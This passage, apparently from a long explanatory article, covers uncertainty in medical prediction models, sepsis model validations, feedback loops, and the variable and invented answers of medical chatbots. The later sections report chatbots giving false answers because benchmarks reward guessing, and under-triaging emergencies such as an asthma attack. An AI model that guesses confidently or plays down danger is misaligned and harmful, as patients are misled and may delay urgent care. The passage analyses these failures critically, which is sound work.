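Training a neural network also involves chance. It usually starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, so training the same network twice on the same patients produces two different models. Miller and Blume studied this in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), using data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments in which 7% of heart attack patients died within 30 days. They trained each model 100 times on samples of 500 or 5,000 patients. Sometimes they drew a new sample for each run, and sometimes they kept the same sample and varied only the random elements of training. Then they compared the estimates for 10,000 other patients.

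The neural network's estimates varied much more than those from logistic regression, although the two did about equally well on standard measures. Accuracy, one of those measures, is not very informative here because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. Most of the variation was among high-risk patients. The threshold was 7%, so the recommendation did not change for a patient whose estimate moved between, say, 25% and 45%.

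Miller and Blume also ran a simulation in which they knew every patient's true risk and set the decision threshold near 53%. They repeatedly trained a network on new samples of 500 patients. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the 95% range of its estimates averaged 49 percentage points, and two versions of the network led to opposite decisions about 40% of the time. For patients with a true risk of 80% to 90%, the range averaged 32 points, but the decisions differed only 0.3% of the time.

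They claim that the random elements of training can cause about as much variation as drawing a new sample, but their simulation supports a weaker claim. For patients at 40% to 50%, randomness alone gave the same network a range of 0.14 with 500 training patients, well below the 0.49 from drawing new samples. With 5,000 patients, the ranges were closer, at 0.09 and 0.15. Logistic regression fitted with a standard method gave the same estimates each time on the same data, so a hospital can avoid this source of variation if the simpler model performs as well.

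Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) also used GUSTO-I in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, building a model from only 500 of its patients. One patient's estimated risk of death was 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%. The whole interval is above Miller and Blume's 7% threshold, so a doctor using that threshold would make the same decision anywhere within it. The patient and his family might still care a lot whether his risk was 8% or 58%.

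In another of their examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The model's formula gives 5.1%, but the average over the plausible versions of the model is 4.7%, which would lead him to decline. He has little to lose either way because both estimates are so close to his threshold.

Medical images raise the same problem. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each network, varying only the random starting values in its last layer. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the copy ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. All 50 copies gave some images the same wrong diagnosis, so a doctor can't assume that a diagnosis is right just because every copy gives it.

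### Can a model with uncertain estimates still help?

A woman's estimate can move from 4% to 31% because of choices she never hears about. Barreñada and colleagues argue that using a model to guide decisions is still justified, because it can improve results for a population even though its estimates for individuals are uncertain. They accept that two equally useful models may recommend treatment for different people.

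Suppose 1,000 women have ovarian tumours and 100 of them have cancer. Models A and B each find 95 of the cancers and lead to 300 unneeded operations, but the five women whose cancers they miss are different. A woman whose cancer model A misses would have been better off at a hospital that used model B, but nobody could have told her so in advance. Before the test, both models offered her the same chances. If finding a cancer is worth nine times the harm of an unneeded operation, either model gives a net benefit of 95 × 9 − 300 = 555. Operating on everyone gives 100 × 9 − 900 = 0, and operating on no one also gives 0.

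Anyone sceptical of the models also has to say what the doctor should use instead. The practitioners in Morgan's survey disagreed so widely about the same mammogram result that unaided judgement may well vary at least as much as the models do.

The reply holds only if someone has shown that the particular model in use is beneficial. Barreñada and colleagues measured this with relative utility, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than the best simple policy, such as operating on everyone. With 10,000 training patients and everything varied, the median was 0.18, but individual models ranged from −1.5 to 0.84, so some did worse than operating on everyone. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is beneficial just because similar models are. The negative scores don't prove that those models would harm patients, because the test was very small. Only 49 of the 100 test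 patients had cancer, and by the study's formula a single missed cancer lowers the score by about 0.18.

Models that look equally good may also differ in accuracy. Some of the breast ultrasound networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained differed in accuracy by up to 16%, but there were too few test images to show that any was better than another. A larger test might have shown this. Likewise, if model A gives a large group of women a risk of about 6% and model B gives the same women about 16%, their diagnoses will show which model is closer. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that a procedure called Reconcile can make the predictions of different models agree while keeping them accurate. But *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* points out that models can fit the data on many groups equally well and still give individuals very different estimates,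 so this can't settle every case.

Stern draws a stricter conclusion than Barreñada and colleagues. He argues that conflicting estimates weaken the case for using risk models in the care of individuals, though not the economic case for using them to allocate resources. He cites Lemeshow and colleagues, who accepted intensive care models for purposes such as comparing units and discussing a patient's prospects, but not for deciding a patient's care.

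That seems too strict for a decision like referring a woman to a surgeon, where the threshold already allows for errors and her doctor can order more tests. The argument is much more convincing for withdrawing intensive care, because the decision may be final and another valid model might have given the patient a risk of death 20 percentage points lower. Barreñada and colleagues also want models to inform decisions, not dictate them. They add that an estimate always describes a group, however narrow, so it is never personalized, although the conversation between doctor and patient can be.

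### How much better data could help

Much of the uncertainty called aleatoric, or irreducible, may be irreducible only for a given set of facts about the patient. Suppose 100 women have the same values for every variable in a model, and 10 of them have cancer. A new blood test splits them into a group of 20, of whom 8 have cancer, and a group of 80, of whom 2 do. The model can now give the first group a risk of 40% and the second 2.5%. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, statisticians measure the remaining uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the risk. Before the test it was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Afterwards the average is 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.025 × 0.975), or about 0.068, so the test has removed a quarter of the uncertainty that looked irreducible.

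Each fact added to a model divides patients into smaller groups. Twenty yes-or-no facts create more than a million possible groups, and a developer with data on 10,000 patients will have nobody in most of them. The model's predictions for those groups then depend on assumptions, such as that each risk factor has the same effect in everyone. Adding facts can therefore reduce aleatoric uncertainty while increasing estimation and model uncertainty.

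The limit also depends on what the model predicts. An ovarian tumour is already benign or malignant when the doctor examines it, and a pathologist can usually tell which after surgery. The uncertainty before surgery comes from what the scan and the blood test can't show, so a better test could in principle remove most of it. A heart attack in eight years' time, however, depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

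According to Rosenthal and Sabuncu, larger models and more computing power can improve predictions only up to the limit that the existing data allow. To raise that limit, researchers have to take better measurements or record something new, such as readings from wearable devices or the genetic differences between cells in one tumour. Some errors come from the experts whose diagnoses the model learns from, since two specialists may classify the same sample differently. Other uncertainty may be truly random, as with the mutations that drive a cancer's evolution.

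Even where better measurement helps, it can be expensive. Rosenthal and Sabuncu cite meteorological research which found that extending weather forecasts by three to five days would require atmospheric sensors with ten times their present resolution. They expect more powerful MRI scanners to improve diagnosis too, but at great expense and perhaps with diminishing returns. Medicine also lacks good tools for measuring how close a model is to its limit. Rosenthal and Sabuncu therefore advise scepticism when a paper reports accuracy well above 90%, since the researchers may have made the task easier than real practice or included some test patients in the training data.

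## Why a model's accuracy changes between hospitals and over time

A model that worked well in its developers' tests can give many more false alarms at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later. The usual reason is dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) lists causes such as the passage of time and differences in patient demographics, disease stage or scanner. Dataset shift is also the main source of applicability uncertainty in an individual patient's estimate.

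Researchers have closely studied changes in the accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018 and a revised one in 2022, and hundreds of hospitals use one or the other.

### A different base rate

Suppose a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are sick uses the test from the table of 1,000 patients, which has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of every 1,000 patients, the test flags 80 of the 100 who are sick and 45 of the 900 who are healthy, so 80 of its 125 alarms are right, a positive predictive value of 64%. At a clinic where only 2% of patients are sick, that value falls to the 25% shown in the table.

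Risk estimates go wrong in the same way. A model built in the first clinic would give a flagged patient in the second a risk estimate of 64%. The odds of disease before the test are 1 to 9 in the first clinic and 1 to 49 in the second. If the base rate is the only difference, multiplying every patient's odds by 9/49, or about 0.18, corrects the estimates. The flagged patient's odds of 80 to 45 then become about 0.33 to 1, a probability of 25%.

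The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because the model still ranks the patients in the same order. Sensitivity and specificity don't change either. Staff would notice that more of the alarms are false, and a calibration check would show that the estimates are too high.

### Different patients

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change between hospitals because their patients differ. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised Epic model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to staff. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from barely ill to critically ill, so they are fairly easy to rank by risk. In intensive care, many patients have abnormal vital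 signs whether or not they are developing sepsis.

Age has a similar effect. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model at three Boston-area hospitals, counting a score of 25 or more as an alert. Among hospitalizations without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged 0.8% for patients under 34 and 32% for patients over 69. Alerts were also less reliable in the older group, with a positive predictive value of 14%, compared with 23% in the younger group. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which by itself should have raised this value, but the higher rate of false alarms outweighed it.

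### Different measurements and definitions

Two hospitals may also record the same facts differently. Epic advised hospitals that the revised model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how fast they get one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Because the published accuracy figures omit them, this kind of failure is easy to overlook.

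The definition of the outcome can also change a model's measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues compared the model's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, was met in 5,832 visits, and the model's AUROC was 0.89. The definition the government uses to judge hospital quality was met in 2,366 visits, with an AUROC of 0.94, and one for public health surveillance was met in 3,881, with an AUROC of 0.85. The patients and the model were the same, so these differences came entirely from what counted as sepsis and when it was considered to start.

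### Changed treatment

The outcomes in a developer's data depend on how doctors treated patients at the time. If 20% of patients with some infection used to die and a new drug halves that, a model built on the old records will still predict a 20% risk. It may rank patients by risk as well as before, in which case the error shows up in its calibration but not in its AUROC.

Davis and colleagues (2017) found this pattern when they followed seven models that predict kidney injury for nine years in American veterans' hospitals. The models kept ranking patients well but increasingly overstated the risk, which could reflect changes in the patients as well as in treatment. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the revised Epic model between March and August 2024, but that is a short period, and their weekly checks did not include calibration.

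### Incidental features of the training data

Some features of the training data are associated with a disease only because of how a particular hospital works. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared on about 34% of the X-rays from one and 1% from the other. The networks could identify almost perfectly where an X-ray was taken, so a network could improve its score by treating the institution as a sign of pneumonia. The AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. A model that relies on such a feature passes its developers' tests, and its accuracy drops only when the feature is no longer associated with the disease.

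### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built and tested the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

A team at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Its paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 843 of the alerts (about 12%) were correct. Of the patients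 it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should precede real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team checking many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one to reduce false alarms. The point about thresholds is fair, but a higher one would have missed even more sepsis cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, but staff would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of those patients.

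Epic and the University of Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but calls its definition, based on billing codes alone, imprecise. The definition may explain much of the gap between their results. Dutta and colleagues cite another study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range. However, the pooled AUROC from independent tests in the systematic review was 0.65, and the results varied greatly between hospitals.

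Another likely cause is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a rising score could reflect the doctor's own suspicion. This makes a model look accurate in old records but gives the doctor no warning. Dutta and colleagues cite an analysis by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when they counted only scores from before treatment.

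### The revised version

Epic's revised sepsis model combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. In Epic's own tests, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025 at four American health systems, after each had tuned it to local data. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

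| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The revised version did better than the original at all four systems, where the original's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most alerts were still false. To catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, staff must deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

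MetroHealth had the best AUROC in the table, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was so much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's base rate of 6.4%, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 50%. One hospital also shouldn't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

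Wong and colleagues think that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, which also treats more complex patients. The researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting those as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although many of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert.

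Mass General Brigham had also trained the model on its own records. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold balancing sensitivity and specificity flagged 21% of hospital visits there and caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flags were correct. No threshold raised that share above 50%.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local tuning and showed how much its apparent accuracy depends on the method of counting. They first used the usual method, which counts each hospitalization once, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive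 value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one fires, so that staff aren't overwhelmed. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silence later alerts in patients who later develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts but acknowledge that it doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

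By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version. More than 100 organizations were still using the first one, despite consistent evidence that the revision is better.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Developers normally test a model on cases they held back from the same data they trained it on. Many models can do equally well on such a test, and the test doesn't show which of them will fail at another hospital because they rely on features that are missing there. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper.

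Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff use a portable machine for patients who are too ill to move, who make up 80 of the 100 with pneumonia and 45 of the other 900. Model A examines the lungs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Model B flags every X-ray from the portable machine, which gives it the same sensitivity and specificity. Model B would flag every patient at a hospital that X-rays everyone with a portable machine and nobody at a hospital without one, while model A could work equally well at all three hospitals.

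Real models usually mix useful and incidental features, so the differences are less extreme. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting point. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

The ovarian tumour experiment by Barreñada and colleagues later tested a related idea in medicine. Their models disagreed partly because they had trained on patients from different hospitals. But all 100 test patients came from Leuven, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models' accuracy would have diverged in a new hospital. To find that out, researchers have to test models on cases where a suspected incidental feature is absent or no longer goes with the disease.

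### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction can also change the data by changing what doctors do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 20 of the patients develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. Of the 80 warnings that look like false alarms, 20 led to treatment that prevented the problem, but nobody can tell which 20.

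Retraining the model on these records could undo the benefit. It would estimate a 20% risk for such patients, which might be too low to trigger a warning. Without a warning, doctors would stop giving the early treatment and the risk would return to 40%.

An alert can also cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. Under the Sepsis-3 definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both, a patient with some other problem may count as a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the revised model's accuracy, since all four systems were using its alerts. They found that sepsis was no more common than before the systems adopted the revised model, which suggests the effect was small. But the older version was already producing alerts at all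 four, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

### Predictions of futility

A prediction that treatment is futile can lead to the death it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides to offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO and dies. The same happens to others like her, and when the developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, it predicts that no such patient will survive. ECMO might have improved enough in those years to save some of these patients, but the hospital wouldn't find out because none of them received it.

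van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can cause such harm while its AUROC rises. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

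Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months, which gives an AUROC of about 0.65. Without it, 70 and 20 survive. The AUROC rises to about 0.75 because the gap between the groups has widened, although 20 more people have died.

Calibration does change in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. For the simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone alike, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it cannot have improved any treatment decision. If a change in treatment had affected outcomes, the old estimates would no longer match them. A loss of calibration can therefore indicate benefit, as with the blood pressure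 warnings, or harm, as with the radiotherapy. A hospital can see whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted, but a change in the kind of patients it admits could produce the same difference.

Successful treatment can in principle lower a model's AUROC after the model comes into use. But it can't explain much of the low AUROC in the 2021 Michigan study, because only a few units there were receiving the alerts at the time.

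*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that a prediction can be self-fulfilling even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors predict that a patient will die and withdraw life support, but she would have died anyway, the prediction changed only how she died. In the records, her death looks the same as the death of a patient who could have lived, so doctors can't tell from either one whether the prediction was right.

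*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and studying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Their outcomes are informative, but doctors may have treated these patients because they seemed stronger than the others, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is.

Balcarcel's and van Amsterdam's teams worked from constructed examples or simulations, so their results show how these effects can arise but not how often. Both teams recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under a particular treatment, such as her chance of survival with ECMO and without it. A hospital could then offer ECMO to the patients it would help most instead of those most likely to survive. Ideally, such a model would be built with data from randomized trials. Without trial data,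 its developers must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, which they usually cannot check.

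## Why language models give varying and false medical answers

Once trained, an ordinary risk model gives the same estimate whenever someone enters the same facts. But a chatbot may tell one person with a wheeze to see a doctor tomorrow and another with the same wheeze to go to hospital now, and either answer may include an invented fact. The variation comes largely from how language models generate text, while the invented facts have more to do with how developers train and test the models.

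### How a language model produces an answer

A language model divides a question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and converts the scores into the probability that each token comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that ends the answer. A 200-word answer therefore takes at least 200 choices, and each depends on all the text before it.

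The software usually samples, which means that it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, then:

P(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model has written "You should see a doctor" and, at a temperature of 1, the next word is "today" with a probability of 60%, "tomorrow" with 30% and "if" with 10%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of 1, two patients whose answers had both reached this point would get different next words 54% of the time. The rest of each answer would depend on that word, since "if" has to be followed by a condition.

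Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same question may get different answers. This is because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits would add 0.4 to 1,000 and get 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and how they do so can depend on how many other people's questions they are processing. The effect on a score is tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

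### Asking the same question twice

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, measured this variation in chatbots as patients use them. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 150 questions about breathing problems, then repeated the questions in new conversations about ten days later. Doctors who didn't know which model had written an answer judged the two answers clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The advice changed on the other 9, 16 and 23 questions, respectively. The researchers could not control the temperature or see exactly which version was running, so model updates may have caused some of the changes.

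A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, an earlier version of ChatGPT sorted 150 messages from imaginary kidney patients by urgency, and it got 140 right in each of two rounds. But the number of non-urgent messages it sorted correctly fell from 49 to 46, while the number of emergencies it sorted correctly rose from 46 to 49. At least six messages were therefore sorted correctly in one round and incorrectly in the other.

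### Why models invent answers

Random sampling explains why a model's answers vary, but not why it outputs a false answer instead of "I don't know". For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

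In the first stage, a model learns to assign high probability to text like the text in its training data. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier task of recognizing one. Any language model can be turned into a test of truth by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. If this test often confuses true and false statements, then the model must be giving a lot of probability to false ones, and it will sometimes produce them. They prove that:

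Rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are true and half are false. V and E are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, respectively, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is very small. If δ is small too, a model that can't recognize the right birthday will often state a wrong one.

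Nobody can work out a birthday from a general pattern, so a model has to learn it from its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of facts that appear exactly once in that data gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The reasoning is that if many facts appear only once, many others don't appear at all. By the same logic, a model should be more reliable on the usual dose of a common drug, which appears in thousands of documents, than on an exception for a rare disease that appears in one.

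In the second stage, developers adjust the model to give more useful answers, and they could train it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 700 of 1,000 questions. For the other 300, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 60 right. The second model scores 760 and the first scores 700, although the second also gives 240 false answers. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

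"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 760 − 240 = 520, below the cautious model's score.

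The first part of the argument assumes error-free training data, which makes it stronger because real data contain mistakes that a model can also learn. But it applies to a model that is well calibrated after the first stage of training, and the second stage can change that calibration. Kalai and colleagues accept that invented answers aren't inevitable, because a program that looks up a fixed set of facts and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never invent one. They also treat every false answer as equally bad, which is a serious simplification in medicine. Their argument about incentives is mathematical, and they don't test whether different grading would make medical chatbots safer.

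Letting a model search for documents often reduces invented answers, but the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Models also make mistakes that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps, counted it correctly. Similarly, a chatbot can have all the relevant facts about a patient and still misjudge how urgently the patient needs care.

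### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on triage, or how urgently a patient needs care, two days later, when it ran on gpt-5-mini thinking. The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They gave the chatbot each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend had made a misleading comment about the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses.

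Three doctors had already decided how urgent the case in each vignette was. They accepted only one level of urgency for half the vignettes, and the table shows the 480 responses to that half.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correctly triaged | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
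| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The figures of 35% and 48% are therefore rates of correct triage. They are easy to misread because the paper's abstract puts them directly after the words "most dangerous failures", and epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) wrongly presents them as error rates. The error rates were 65% for patients who could have stayed at home and 52% for emergencies.

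That 52% is 33 of 64 responses about only two illnesses: an asthma attack that rescue inhalers had only partly relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of these answers, ChatGPT Health noted a warning sign in the blood tests but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the ketoacidosis case from symptoms alone, but did so in 5 of 16 responses when it also had the test results. It correctly sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes textbook emergencies but does worse when the danger depends on how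 the illness may develop.

The misleading comments, though irrelevant, changed the advice mainly in cases where the doctors had accepted two adjacent levels of urgency. The advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a comment and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette, and it doesn't mean that a shift was 11.7 times as likely. It also covers shifts in either direction, and 21 of the 40 were towards less urgent care, so it doesn't measure how much playing down symptoms raises the chance of less urgent advice.

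In a set of cases about suicidal thoughts, a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking an overdose, and a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger, the banner appeared in none.

### Was the test fair?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in real use. In a statement reported by Medical Economics, the company said it had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers had told the chatbot to choose one of four letters after a single message, even if it would normally ask a question first.

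One of the journal's reviewers had raised a similar objection, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026). The reviewer also pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that the 16 variants barely changed the answers, so the 960 tests were not really separate. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their tidy descriptions were easier to assess than real messages, because patients leave things out. That reply is reasonable as far as missing information goes, but it doesn't account for follow-up questions, which could supply that information.

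Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they used newer general models. In one experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and asked each model for a multiple-choice letter 25 times and a prose answer 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care but recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 letter answers and all 25 prose answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got all 25 right in both formats.

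That seems to support OpenAI's position, but the researchers' second experiment counts against it. They gave the original 60 vignettes twice to each of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 8 of 48 emergency responses (17%). When the researchers rewrote the same cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. All of these errors were recommendations to get care the same day. The four-level scale had no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now," so these answers were scored as the less urgent one. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if they had some further sign, and a one-message test can't show what would have happened next.

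The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions, which had no misleading comment or trouble getting care. But the retest doesn't show that the newer models are reliable. With the original prompt, they got the asthma case without test results wrong in 8 of 12 attempts, though they made no errors on the other cases. Small changes in the patient's description also affected the advice. Across the 16 variants of that asthma case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care only 7 times, while GPT-5.2 did so every time.

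### The same cases with OpenEvidence

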